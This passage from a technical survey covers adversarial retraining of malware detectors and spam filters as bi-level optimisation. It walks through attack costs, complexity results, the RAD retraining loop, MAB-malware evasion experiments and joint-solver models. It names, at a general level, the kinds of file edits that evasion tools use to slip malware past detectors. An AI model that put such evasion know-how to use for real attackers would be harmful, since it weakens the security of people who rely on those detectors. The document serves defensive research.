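The formula assumes that every attack yields a training example, but builders often add only the successful ones. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) did this for three malware families in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, and kept the successful attacks from all earlier rounds. For the DCRat family, the attacker found 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds, so the defender's training sets contained 155, 310 and 465 adversarial files. The total of 930 matches the formula. For the Mokes family, the attacker found 130, 139, 5 and 4 new files in successive rounds, so the training sets contained 951 adversarial files in total. If the attacker had found 130 in every round, the total would have been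 1,300.

The attacking work did not shrink in the same way, because the attacker started again from all the original malware in every round. A search that fails usually runs until it reaches its limit, so it takes more computation than one that succeeds early. The section "Alternating between attack and full retraining" gives the query counts. Jurečková and colleagues used only 500 files per family, half of them malicious, to keep the computation manageable.

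The timings from Louthánová and colleagues give an idea of the cost at a larger scale. The last column multiplies their average time by 100,000 files:

| Attack | Attacker's access | Limit per file | Average seconds per file | Machine-days for 100,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-malware | Black-box | 10 edits | 5.73 | 6.6 |
| GAMMA padding | Black-box | 500 queries | 87.61 | 101 |
| Partial DOS | White-box | 50 steps | 99.27 | 115 |
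| GAMMA section-injection | Black-box | 500 queries | 118.47 | 137 |
| Full DOS | White-box | 50 steps | 169.08 | 196 |

The two DOS attacks use gradients to change bytes in an old part of the file header, so access to the gradient does not guarantee a fast attack. The times are not fully comparable, however, because Gym-malware attacked a detector made of decision trees, while the other four attacked a neural network that reads the file's raw bytes. Gym-malware's time also excludes training the agent on 3,000 malicious files, which a defender might have to repeat whenever the detector changes.

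Failed attacks also increase the time needed to produce each useful example. Files changed by Gym-malware evaded commercial antivirus products 44.11% of the time on average, and files changed by GAMMA section-injection 10.92%. Dividing the average time per file by these rates gives about 13 seconds per evasive file for Gym-malware and 18 minutes for GAMMA section-injection. A defender attacking its own detector would have different success rates, but would need to do the same calculation.

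At 5.73 seconds per file, attacking every malicious file in the EMBER2024 training set would take 87 machine-days per round. Doing so in every pass of a 90-pass training run would take more than 21 machine-years. Attacking real program files is therefore much more practical in a few rounds of retraining than inside every training step.

### Independent and linked attacks

All these totals multiply the computation for one attack by the number of attacks, which is valid only if the attacks are independent. They are independent in the lower-level problem set out earlier, because the attacker's total loss has a separate term for each attacked input and each change has its own limits. For a fixed detector, the lower level therefore splits into m small minimisation problems, one for each attacked input, and the computation grows linearly with m. The min-max problem of Wong and colleagues has the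 same structure, with a separate maximum for each example inside the defender's sum.

Independent attacks can also run at the same time. A hundred identical machines could share the 87 machine-days and finish in about 21 hours. The *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset* project divided its input into 2,000 to 4,000 parts and ran many of them at once on a server with a 64-core processor. The software restarted an unresponsive part once before abandoning it, so using small parts also limited the number of files lost. The retraining rounds must still run in order because the attacks in each round need the detector from the previous round.

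Attacks become linked when they share a limit. In the threshold example, where the spam messages score 4, 5 and 6, the spammer can lower every score by up to 2.5, so two messages get past a filter with t = 3. If 2.5 is instead the total reduction for all three messages, the spammer can get only one through and has to choose which. With m messages that differ in value and in the reduction they need, this is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra message.

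A shared budget need not require so much computation in practice. The attacker can set a penalty for each unit of reduction, decide separately for each message whether delivery is worth the penalty, and adjust the penalty until the total fits the budget. The running time is then linear in m again, multiplied by the number of penalty values tried. The chosen set can be worse than the best one, but usually by no more than the value of one message.

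Solving for independent attacks jointly can take far more computation than solving for each one separately. Some bi-level methods solve the equations for all the best responses together. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks with 100 adjustable features each. Solving a separate set of 100 linear equations for each attack takes about 670 million arithmetic operations in total. Solving all 100,000 equations as one dense system takes about a million times as many. Doubling the number of attacks doubles the work for the separate systems and multiplies it by eight for the dense one.

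The defender's parameters w complicate this because they appear in the equations for every attack and so connect them. A solver can still eliminate each attack's unknowns first, leaving a final system that contains only w. The amount of computation still grows linearly with m, but the final system is too large if the detector is a network with millions of parameters. Memory also limits these solvers, as "Solving both levels together as one problem" explains.

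### What the worst-case results mean

Complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem's hardest inputs grows with input size. As *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains, a yes/no problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if an algorithm can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most researchers think no such algorithm exists. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

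The simplest bi-level problems have linear objectives and constraints and continuous variables. A single-level linear problem is in P, but nesting one inside another makes it much harder. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) credits Jeroslow with the first proof that the two-level problem is NP-hard, and Hansen and colleagues with showing that the min-max case is NP-hard too. It adds a proof for the pessimistic version. Even checking whether a given solution is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it, is NP-hard. The threshold example, with its two separate ranges of best thresholds, suggests why. With many features and parameters, there can be too many such ranges to examine.

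Yes/no variables make the problem harder still, because verifying a proposed detector means showing that no attack does too much damage, which is itself a hard search. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, report that the linear problem with yes/no variables is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe to be larger than NP. The corresponding problem with whole-number variables is in NP if the number of lower-level variables is fixed. Limiting the attacker can also make verification easier. If each attack may change at most three yes/no features, the number of queries needed to check every attack grows only with the cube of q, so verifying a detector still takes polynomial time.

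The attacker's problem can be hard even without the upper level. A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. According to *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), deciding whether such a network has an adversarial example within a given limit on the change to each feature is NP-complete. Verifying a proposed attack takes only one run of the network. Proving that no attack exists is coNP-complete, and theorists doubt that such proofs can always be short and quick to verify. For some restricted classifiers, attacks can be found in polynomial time.

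These results provide little information about how computation grows with the number of examples. The difficulty of attacking a ReLU network depends on the network and the number of features, and a million independent attacks take about a million times as much computation as one. The results also concern exact solutions, whereas PGD always stops after K steps, so the defender knows its running time in advance.

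A worst-case proof does not show that typical detectors are difficult to attack. Theorists prove hardness by constructing cases that encode other hard problems, and a trained detector may not resemble those cases. Mądry and colleagues note that earlier researchers had concluded that the attacker's problem was intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation. In their experiments on images, the loss rose steadily during PGD and levelled off after a few steps.

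The results for malware are less reassuring, because the edits are discrete and the search often stops before finding all the evasions it could. When Louthánová and colleagues ran Gym-malware again on the files that antivirus products had caught, the average evasion rate rose from 44.11% to 58.35%. Some of the increase may come from allowing more edits per file rather than from a better search. Either way, a defender who plans for a single run would train on only some of the evasions that a more persistent attacker could find.

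## Alternating between attack and full retraining

The simplest approach to the bi-level problem is to solve its two halves in turn. The defender trains a detector with the attacks held fixed, attacks it with the detector held fixed, and repeats. The first step is ordinary training and the second is an ordinary attack, so a defender who can already do both needs little new software. The loop is:

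1. Train the detector on the original data and all the adversarial examples collected so far.
2. Attack the new detector, starting from each of the m original malicious examples.
3. Add every attacked version that evades the detector and is not already in the training data, with the label "malicious".
4. If step 3 added nothing, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

### The loop on a small example

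In the earlier spam filter example, legitimate messages score 0, 1 and 2, spam scores 4, 5 and 6, and the spammer can lower any score by up to 2.5. The best thresholds make one error. Suppose training puts the threshold t halfway between the highest legitimate score and the lowest spam score, and the spammer moves any spam that can evade the filter to 0.1 below t.

| Round | Threshold t | Original scores of the spam that evades | Score added to the training data |
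|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 2.9 (twice) |
| 2 | 2.45 | 4 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 2.175 | 4 | 2.075 |
| 4 | 2.0375 | 4 | 1.9375 |

The first retraining reduces the spam that gets through from two messages to one, which is the best any threshold can do. Later rounds bring no further improvement, but the attack finds a new evasion in each one, so the loop continues.

The attack in round 4 lands at 1.9375, below the legitimate message at 2, so any threshold must misclassify at least one training example. If t stays at 2.0375, the classifier misses the new attack. The spammer then repeats it, and the loop stops because the attack is no longer new, with spam still getting through. If t moves to about 1.47, halfway between 1 and 1.9375, the classifier wrongly flags the legitimate message, but evasion ends because the spammer cannot get any message below 1.5.

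The number of rounds depends on how far below the threshold the spammer stops, even though this makes no difference to the spammer. With a margin of one millionth instead of 0.1, the loop takes 20 rounds to reach the same point. If the spammer always stops a tenth of the way from the threshold down to 2, the attacks never cross the legitimate message and the loop never ends.

### What the loop guarantees when it stops

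Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, studied this loop under the name RAD. RAD works with any learning method that accepts labelled examples, including decision trees and naive Bayes. The attacker can be any procedure that takes a detector and a malicious example and returns a changed example, or the original if no change is worthwhile. This procedure can be an optimiser or a model of how real people behave.

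They measure a detector by its adversarial risk, R(w). This is the loss on the legitimate examples, plus the loss on the malicious examples after the attacker has responded to w, plus a penalty for large parameters. Let T(w) be the loss on the final training set with the same penalty, and w̄ the detector that the loop returns. The proof has three steps:

1. The loop stopped, so the attacker's response to w̄ is already in the training set for every malicious example.
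2. T(w̄) therefore includes every term of R(w̄), along with the losses on the unchanged malicious examples and on earlier attacks. Losses are never negative, so T(w̄) ≥ R(w̄).
3. R(w̄) cannot be below the lowest adversarial risk of any detector, so T(w̄) ≥ R(w̄) ≥ min R.

Li and colleagues summarise this by saying that retraining minimises an upper bound on the optimal adversarial risk. Training does minimise T, and T is never below min R, but this does not guarantee that minimising T also minimises the adversarial risk. For a detector other than w̄, T(w) can be lower than R(w), because the attacker might respond to that detector with an example that is not in the training set.

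The bound is most useful when the final training loss is close to zero, because the adversarial risk on the training data must then also be close to zero. Otherwise the gap between the two can be large. Suppose the training set contains one malicious file and ten attacked versions of it, all eleven with a loss of 0.1. They contribute 1.1 to T, but the attacker can send only one version at a time, so the file contributes 0.1 to R.

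The extra copies can also lead to a worse detector. Suppose that two legitimate messages, instead of one, score 2 in the spam example. A threshold just above 2 still gives one error, but a threshold between 1 and 1.5 now gives two. Suppose also that the spammer's margin varies a little, so that with t at 2.0375 the same message gets through at 1.94, then 1.93, then 1.92. The training data now contains three versions of one message, and missing all three adds more to the training loss than flagging two legitimate messages. Training moves t to about 1.46, no spam can evade the filter, and the loop stops with twice as many errors as necessary. The theorem still holds, since the final training loss of 2 is above the minimum risk of 1.

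Li and colleagues point out that a defender who tries to correct this by removing old adversarial examples or giving them less weight loses the guarantee, because the proof holds only if every response stays in the training set at full weight. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, a longer treatment of the same method, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) add that the guarantee also fails for methods that create adversarial examples between the small updates of a single training run, especially if those examples replace the originals.

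### When the attack search is imperfect

The proof covers only the attacks that the defender's search finds. Finding the best evasion is NP-hard in many attack models, and a real attacker may find a better one than the defender did.

Li and colleagues use an attack model in which this problem sometimes disappears. If f is the detector's score, positive for inputs that it flags, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

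f(x) + c(x, z)

where c is the cost of changing the original z into x. If the result still has a positive score, the attacker gives up and sends z. When the features are continuous and the detector adds up a weight for each one, this sum has a single lowest point, because the cost curves upwards like a bowl. An optimiser can find that point quickly, and there are no ties between attacks.

For other detectors, the attacker uses a search called coordinate greedy. It picks a feature at random, changes it in the way that lowers the sum most, and repeats this until the improvement is negligible. With continuous features, it instead takes a small step along the slope. The search can get stuck at a point that no single change improves, so the attacker runs it from several random starts and keeps the best result.

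They then extend the theorem to searches that sometimes fail. Let s be the probability that the search misses the best attack on an example. For a loss that is at least 1 whenever the detector makes an error, the upper bound on the lowest achievable number of errors increases by

m·s + ½ × [√(ln² p − 8·m·s·ln p) − ln p]

and the new bound holds with probability at least 1 − p. With 1,000 malicious examples, a 1% failure rate and p = 0.05, the increase is about 19 errors. If half the searches failed, it would exceed 500 and the bound would be of little use.

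A defender cannot easily know s, since one who could recognise the best attack would not need the estimate. In Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, s fell quickly towards zero as they added restarts. They acknowledge that the number of restarts needed can grow exponentially in general, so this result may not hold for detectors they did not try.

### Experiments with spam and handwritten digits

Li and colleagues tested the loop on Enron emails, described by the frequencies of 2,000 words, and on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. The detectors were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both add up weighted features, and a neural network with three hidden layers. Without retraining, the detectors did much worse when the attacker's penalty for changing inputs was low. After retraining, their accuracy stayed high and hardly depended on that penalty. On unattacked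 inputs, the retrained detectors were never significantly worse than the originals and sometimes better, although the loop gives malicious examples extra weight. In runs where the loop met its stopping condition, it took 5 to 20 rounds.

Retraining also protected the filter in a test where the defender misjudged the attacker's costs. The defender assumed that the cost of a change grows exponentially with its size, but it actually grew with the square of the size.

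Li and colleagues also tested retraining on data from an earlier experiment, in which volunteers had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. They used a model trained to imitate the volunteers as the attacker in the loop, then tested the filter on the volunteers' actual submissions. Retraining improved detection of these messages. The volunteers were much less successful than the automated attacks, which suggests that automated attacks exaggerate the risk in many settings. However, that conclusion is based on only ten emails, and professional spammers may be more persistent than volunteers.

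In most of these tests, the final evaluation used the same kind of attack search as the retraining loop. That search also changed the features directly, which Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) describe as conventional but a simplified model of evasion. The simplification matters less for word counts than for malware, where the attacker has to change a working file.

### Comparison with a mixed-integer program

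The same researchers compared the loop with a method that solves both levels together, to find out how much the loop loses by treating them separately. A mixed-integer linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can find a solution and prove that it is optimal, but their running time can grow very quickly with the number of variables.

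In the program developed by Li and Vorobeychik, the main unknowns are the weights of a linear detector and a set of yes/no variables, one for each pairing of a malicious example with a possible attack. Constraints make each attacker choose exactly one attack, the best one available against the weights. They therefore determine which attack each example would become for any weights the solver tries.

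The main obstacle is the number of possible attacks, since even 30 yes/no features allow more than a billion inputs. The program therefore starts with a short list of random attacks, solves for the weights, finds the best attacks on that solution, adds them to the list and solves again, until the list stops changing. The retraining loop also adds attacks at each round, but as permanent training examples that the detector must keep classifying correctly. In the program, a listed attack is only an option that the attacker may use against the next detector, so the copies that made the spam filter worse do not accumulate.

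The program can become large because it needs a separate variable for every combination of attacker, listed attack and feature. With 100 attackers, 1,000 attacks and 30 features, it has 3 million variables. With 2,000 features instead of 30, it has 200 million.

Even the smaller version requires a shortcut. Li and Vorobeychik introduced the program in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, where they grouped the malicious examples into 100 clusters and treated the average of each cluster as a single attacker. They found that 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the best performance and saved a good deal of time. They describe the result as locally optimal, so the benchmark for the retraining loop is itself an approximation. It is still a strong benchmark, because the program made fewer errors under attack than Brückner and Scheffer's game-theoretic filters on all three datasets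 that Li and Vorobeychik used.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods directly on the Enron emails, using 30 yes/no features. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged messages that really are spam. Retraining scored close to the program, particularly when the attacker's penalty for making changes was not too low, and a support vector machine without retraining scored much worse. They plot the running times without giving exact values, and conclude that retraining is far more scalable. The program could handle at most about 30 features, compared with 2,000 for retraining.

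The loop has been shown to lose little quality only on problems small enough for the program to solve. With 2,000 features, the program gives no solution to compare against, and the loop could be further from the best detector. The program also works only for linear detectors, so the comparison does not cover neural networks or decision trees.

### A test on malware

Jurečková and colleagues applied the loop to real malware in 2026. Their detector was a random forest that used the 2018 version of the EMBER features. A random forest combines the votes of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

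The attacker was MAB-malware, a program that edits Windows files. Its name refers to the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. In MAB-malware, each machine corresponds to a type of edit, such as appending harmless content, adding or renaming a section, erasing certificate or debugging fields, or rewriting code without changing what it does. The program tries edits, favours those that have worked before, and stops when the file evades the detector or the editing budget runs out. It then undoes each edit in turn and keeps only those needed for evasion.

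The study covers three malware families, Mokes, Strab and DCRat, with 250 malicious and 250 benign samples for each. The researchers chose these families because MAB-malware had produced evasive versions of most of their files in earlier work: 2,058 of 2,216 for Mokes, 1,595 of 2,191 for Strab and 1,010 of 1,026 for DCRat.

For each family, they compared a detector without retraining, one retrained once, and one from the full loop. MAB-malware attacked each finished detector afresh, using test files that had played no part in training. The study reports percentages. The file counts in this table are the whole numbers that fit them:

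| Family | Retraining | Evasion rate | Test files that evaded | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | None | 95.83% | 46 of 48 | 15.93 |
| Mokes | Once | 6.25% | 3 of 48 | 932.33 |
| Mokes | Full loop | 0% | 0 of 48 | – |
| Strab | None | 77.36% | 41 of 53 | 31.17 |
| Strab | Once | 45.28% | 24 of 53 | 79.71 |
| Strab | Full loop | 1.89% | 1 of 53 | 3,118 |
| DCRat | None | 96.00% | 48 of 50 | 16.44 |
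| DCRat | Once | 90.00% | 45 of 50 | 60.13 |
| DCRat | Full loop | 0% | 0 of 50 | – |

For Strab and DCRat, the difference between one retraining and the full loop is too large to be explained by which files happened to be in the test set. For Mokes, the difference is only three files, which could be chance. The results with no evasions are also imprecise, because a detector that let through 5% of attacked files in the long run would still show no evasions in about 8% of tests with 50 files.

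Jurečková and colleagues also report that the loop increased the average number of queries needed for evasion by up to a hundred times, from 31 to 3,118. The second number comes from a single Strab file, the only one that evaded the final detector. The averages leave out failed searches, which probably account for most of the queries. If every failed search also took 3,118 queries, attacking all 53 Strab files would take about 39,000 queries against the original detector and 165,000 against the final one, about four times as many. The defender faces the same increase because it has to run these searches in every round.

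Accuracy on unmodified files stayed at 100% for Mokes and rose from 90% to 98% for Strab and from 98% to 100% for DCRat. But each detector had to separate only one family from harmless programs, which is easier than recognising malware in general. Each test set also held only about 50 harmless files, too few to tell a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, a difference that matters a great deal to an antivirus company.

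The study attributes the improvement to the strategic interaction between attacker and defender, but the full loop also had much more attack data. The first round of attacks produced 130 adversarial examples for Mokes, 128 for Strab and 155 for DCRat, while the full loop collected 278, 371 and 465. A fairer test would be to attack the original detector several times with different random choices, until the attacks had produced as many adversarial examples as the loop, and then retrain once. If that detector did just as well, the defender could skip most of the retraining.

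Some of the results are hard to reconcile. After one retraining, only 3 of the 48 Mokes test files evaded the detector. Yet the first two rounds of attacks on the training files found 130 and 139 evasive versions, and one of those rounds must have targeted a detector retrained exactly once. At most 202 malicious Mokes files were outside the test set, so if each gave one version, at least 64% of them evaded that detector. A detector normally does better on files related to its training data than on new ones. The study does not explain the difference, which could come from randomness in training the forest.

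The study's text also doesn't match its tables in places. In the text, the DCRat evasion rate rises slightly to 90% after one retraining, but in the table it falls from 96%. The number of new attacks on Mokes falls to zero in the text, but ends at 4 in the table. For DCRat, the last round in the table produced as many new evasions as the rounds before it. Either the table omits a final round in which the number dropped to zero, or the loop stopped while attacks on the training files were still succeeding.

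Jurečková and colleagues conclude that the process reached an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their evidence is that MAB-malware stopped finding evasions, but a better attack might still find some. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) introduces a stronger attack for yes/no features. The attack evaded four defended malware detectors in over 90% of cases with fewer than 10 changed features, and in all cases when allowed to change up to 20. The paper does not test this loop, but its results show that a low evasion rate under one attack can be a poor predictor of the rate under another.

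### Deciding when to stop

The loop must stop if the attacker can produce only finitely many different inputs, because each round adds at least one new input. This is a weak guarantee, since 2,000 yes/no features allow about 10⁶⁰² possible inputs, and continuous features, as in the spam example, allow infinitely many.

In the malware study, the number of new attacks in each round was an unreliable guide to when to stop retraining. For Mokes, the number rose slightly in the second round and then fell sharply, so a defender who stopped when it no longer fell would have stopped too early. For Strab, the numbers in successive rounds were 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1, so a defender who stopped at 25 would have missed the 99 that followed.

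Li and colleagues suggest limiting the number of rounds or stopping when the detector's parameters barely change. Either rule limits the computation, but the theorem no longer applies, because the final detector may be vulnerable to attacks that are not in the training set. The second rule is also awkward for a random forest, because retraining can change its trees considerably even if its decisions stay nearly the same.

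A safer approach is to set aside some malicious and legitimate examples, attack the malicious ones after every round, and keep the detector with the fewest errors overall, even if it is not the last. In the spam example with two legitimate messages at 2, this would keep a threshold just above 2 and reject the later move to 1.46. This approach requires extra attacks in every round and enough examples set aside to measure both false alarms and evasions.

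## Solving both levels together as one problem

A solver can treat the detector's parameters w and the attacks δ as unknowns in a single problem and adjust them together, instead of alternating between attack and retraining. It replaces the requirement that δ be a best response to w with equations that every best response must satisfy. This removes the need for a separate attack search, but every feature the attacker can change may add another unknown, and memory and time grow quickly with the number of unknowns.

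### An attacker with a single best response

Brückner and Scheffer chose an attacker's loss for which this replacement is exact. A convex loss plus their penalty on the squared distance that each message moves is bowl-shaped, so its gradient is zero only at the attacker's best response. The defender's problem therefore becomes:

minimise F(w, δ) over both w and δ, where ∇_δ f(w, δ) = 0

Here ∇_δ f is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the attack.

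For a filter that adds up weighted features, the equation has a simple meaning. Suppose the attacker changes a message x into x′ and pays ln(1 + eˢ) for its new score s, plus c/2 times the squared distance between x and x′. Setting the gradient to zero gives

x′ = x − (p/c) × w

where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is the probability of spam that the filter gives the changed message. The attacker moves every message in the same direction, directly against the filter's weights, and only the distance differs. With weights (1, 1), c = 0.25 and a message that scores 4, the attacker lowers both features by 2. The score falls to 0, so p is 0.5 and p/c is 2, as the equation requires. The attacker's loss falls from 4.02 to 1.69, of which 1.00 is the penalty for the changes.

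Brückner and Scheffer solve the combined problem by sequential quadratic programming (SQP). At each step, the solver approximates the objective with a quadratic function and the equations with linear ones, solves this simpler problem and moves towards its solution. The linear equations describe how the attack would shift if w changed slightly, so every step takes the attacker's reaction into account. Computing these linear equations requires second derivatives of the attacker's loss.

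The method depends on the attacker's loss being bowl-shaped. If it has several dips, the gradient is zero at the bottom of each one and at the top of every hump between them, so a solver could settle on an attack that a sensible attacker would not use. This requirement also rules out some natural measures of how far a message has moved. Benfield and colleagues point out that cosine similarity, a common measure for text that a language model has turned into vectors, is not convex and so cannot replace the squared distance in this method.

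### An attacker who controls a message generator

In their 2024 model, Benfield and colleagues dropped both the convexity and the single best response. Each message is a list of q yes/no features, one per word. The attacker does not edit particular messages, but adjusts a random generator with two settings per word, α and β. For each generated message and each word, the program draws a number v between 0 and 1 in advance and converts it into a feature value:

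t(v) = ½ × [1 + tanh(α(v − β))]

If α is large, t is close to 0 when v is below β and close to 1 when v is above it. β is therefore roughly the share of generated messages that lack the word. The function is smooth, so the solver can use its gradient, which would be impossible if the feature jumped straight from 0 to 1.

The attacker controls 2q settings, written together as θ, however many messages the generator produces. But the generator picks each word independently, so the generated spam will not reproduce the tendency of some words to occur together in real spam.

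Without a bowl-shaped loss, a zero gradient no longer identifies a best response. Benfield and colleagues start instead from the value function φ(w), the lowest loss that the attacker can reach against detector w. Settings θ are a best response exactly when f(w, θ) ≤ φ(w), whatever the shape of f. From this definition they derive conditions that a locally best detector must satisfy, under technical assumptions about how the set of best responses changes with w. They then add the condition that the attacker's gradient is zero, because the derived conditions do not guarantee that the attack is optimal for the attacker. The full system is:

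1. ∇_w F(w, θ) = 0, which is q equations
2. ∇_θ F(w, θ) − ζ² ∇_θ f(w, θ) = 0, which is 2q equations
3. ∇_θ f(w, θ) = 0, which is 2q equations

The unknowns are the q parameters of the detector, the 2q settings and the number ζ. There are 5q equations in these 3q + 1 unknowns, or 5,000 equations in 3,001 unknowns for the 1,000 words that Benfield and colleagues used. Neither count depends on N, but the time to evaluate the equations grows in proportion to N, because F is a sum over all the training examples.

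With more equations than unknowns, an exact solution may not exist, so the solver looks for values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. It uses the Levenberg-Marquardt method. Let Φ be the list of left-hand sides and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the unknowns. Each step d solves

(JᵀJ + ηI) d = −JᵀΦ

where I is the identity matrix. With η = 0, this step would minimise the sum of squares at once if the equations were linear. A positive η shortens the step and ensures that the system has a solution. Benfield and colleagues start with η = 0.001 and divide it by 10 whenever progress slows. For 1,000 words, the square matrix JᵀJ takes only 72 MB at 8 bytes per number.

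However, the system describes a narrower set of solutions than the original problem. If ∇_θ f is exactly zero, the term with ζ in the second group of equations disappears, and ∇_θ F must be zero too. An exact solution is therefore an attack for which small changes in the settings affect neither side's loss. Brückner and Scheffer's attacker usually stops elsewhere, at a point where moving a message further would still hurt the defender but the penalty for the extra distance would outweigh the attacker's gain.

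The generator can satisfy the equations without producing a good attack. Benfield and colleagues started every α at 1,000, and at that steepness t barely responds to a change in β unless v is within about 0.01 of β. If none of a word's draws is that close, its gradients are almost zero whether or not the generated spam evades the filter. The solver may then keep the messages it started with and train the filter on them. In the experiments, the solver always reached its tolerance, which shows that the equations held to that accuracy but not that the attacker had found a best response.

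### Results on later emails and reviews

Benfield and colleagues tested the 2024 model on 68,338 emails received between 1993 and 2007 and on 3,185,845 genuine and fake Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the earliest 2,000 examples of each and tested on the rest, year by year, so the optimisation problems were small despite the size of the datasets. They generated between 5% and 25% as many messages as there were malicious ones in the training set.

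They measured performance with P4, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the filter recognises both spam and legitimate mail. A filter that flags everything as spam has a P4 of 0, although its F1 score can be high if most of the mail is spam.

On emails up to 2001, the new filter was no better than ordinary logistic regression, and generally worse. It did better on later emails, and in every year from 2003 onwards, at least one amount of generated spam gave a better result than Brückner and Scheffer's model. On the reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's model did better than every version of the new one from 2004 to 2006. From 2007, at least one new version matched or exceeded it each year, and from 2012 to 2014 all of them did better.

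A defender must choose the amount of generated spam before the later emails arrive, so comparing the best version in each year is too favourable to the new model. The best amounts were usually 5% or 7.5%. With 25%, the email filter was the worst of the set in every year except 2003. Benfield and colleagues suggest that too much generated data gives the attacker more influence than is realistic.

Results also depended heavily on the starting values of β. Copying the word frequencies of a random sample of training messages was the most reliable choice, but five such samples still gave noticeably different filters. The steep generator may partly explain this, since a setting with almost no gradient tends to stay where it started.

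### An attacker who edits real messages

The 2025 model gives the attacker m real messages to edit. Benfield and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to turn each email into a vector of q = 512 numbers. The attacker may change the vector as long as its cosine similarity to the original stays above a threshold. The solver changes the vectors directly, so the result may not correspond to any actual email.

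Because of this limit, the gradient no longer has to be zero at the best attack, since the only ways to improve the attack further may be forbidden. The standard conditions for such problems, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, introduce a multiplier for each limit. The multiplier is zero if the message is strictly inside its limit and can be positive only if the message has reached it. To express this either-or rule as an equation, the solver uses

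√(a² + b²) − a − b = 0

which holds exactly when a and b are both at least zero and one of them is zero. For a = 3 and b = 0 the left side is 0, and for a = 3 and b = 4 it is −2. Here a is the multiplier and b is the room left before the message reaches its limit. The attacker's problem is not convex, so these conditions again only narrow down the candidates.

The unknowns are now the detector's q parameters, the mq features of the edited messages and 2m + 1 multipliers, about (m + 1)q in total. There are mq more equations than unknowns, although the paper gives the difference as m.

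With q = 512 and m = 10, there are about 5,600 unknowns, and storing JᵀJ in full takes about 0.25 GB. With m = 1,000, there are about 513,000 unknowns and the matrix takes 2.1 TB. Solving the larger system in this form takes about 750,000 times as much arithmetic. For all the malicious files in the EMBER2024 training set, the matrix would take about 91 million terabytes.

Most entries of J are zero, however, because the attacks are linked only through the detector. Multiplying J by its transpose fills the whole square matrix with nonzero entries, but a solver that works with J itself could store only the nonzero blocks. These would take about 10.5 GB for m = 1,000, growing in proportion to m. Benfield and colleagues state their algorithm in terms of the square matrix.

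The cosine limit also leaves a gap in the model because it restricts the vector's direction but not its length. Multiplying every feature by 10, for example, leaves the similarity unchanged. If any permitted direction gives a negative score, the attacker can lower the score without limit by lengthening the vector. If every permitted direction gives a positive score, the attacker can keep lowering the score by shrinking the vector towards zero, where the similarity is undefined. In both cases, no best response exists. Fixing the length of each vector would solve the problem, but the published equations do not include that condition. The solver still returns an answer because it stops when progress stalls.

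### Results with edited messages

Benfield and colleagues again trained on the earliest 2,000 emails or reviews. They tried 12 combinations of settings, with m = 1, 2, 5 and 10 and similarity thresholds of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. For each test year, they plotted the best classifier found. On both datasets, it scored higher than ordinary logistic regression in every year. It also scored higher than Brückner and Scheffer's model in most years, though not on the emails from 2006. The improvement over the 2024 model was smaller.

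As in the earlier comparison, the best settings were chosen using the test years. A method with 12 settings to choose from each year will usually beat a method with one, even if the settings make only a random difference. The test emails are also historical, a drawback shared with Brückner and Scheffer's experiment.

A second set of tests avoids this problem by holding the settings fixed and taking the median result over 100 random starting points. At a threshold of 0.999, the distance between the constrained model's scores and the ordinary filter's was 0.0068 for m = 1 and 0.0214 for m = 10. If this distance combines all the test years, as it appears to, the median P4 score was within about 0.02 of the ordinary filter's in every year. The difference was not always an improvement. The largest attack set, m = 10, gave the best results in 2001 and 2006 but lower ones in 2002 and 2003.

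Across the 100 starts, results also varied much less with the similarity limit than without it, so Benfield and colleagues conclude that a defender needs to try far fewer starting points. Part of this consistency may arise because a strict limit leaves the attacker little room to affect the filter. The comparison used a threshold of 0.999, which allows the vector to turn by only 2.6 degrees. Benfield and colleagues' example of a realistic attack, a reworded spam email, had a similarity of 0.992, so this threshold would have excluded it. However, the example used vectors of 128 numbers instead of 512, so the two similarities may not be directly comparable. A looser threshold of 0.9 allows a turn of 26 degrees, and its median results were consistently the worst of the three.

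Benfield and colleagues applied the same equations and solver to predicting numbers instead of classes, using 4,898 wines and 414 houses. They attacked 10% of the test examples, giving each simulated attacker a random similarity limit between 0.8 and 1. The error was lowest with one edited example in the wine data and two in the house data. With more edited examples, the error rose and then levelled off near that of ordinary regression, though the house data also gave good results with between 13 and 23 edited examples.

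A single edited wine can matter among about 3,900 training examples because the defender's loss averages the edited and unedited wines separately and then adds the two averages. If only one wine is edited, it carries as much weight as all the unedited ones together. The detailed formulas for the 2025 email model use the same weighting. Increasing m therefore spreads the same total weight over more attacks.

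The regression test is also limited because its simulated attackers responded to an initial set of weights rather than to each finished model. A model can do well on such attacks because they were designed for a different target. Defenders need a test that attacks each trained model afresh, as Jurečková and colleagues did with their malware detectors.

### Small steps in place of a system of equations

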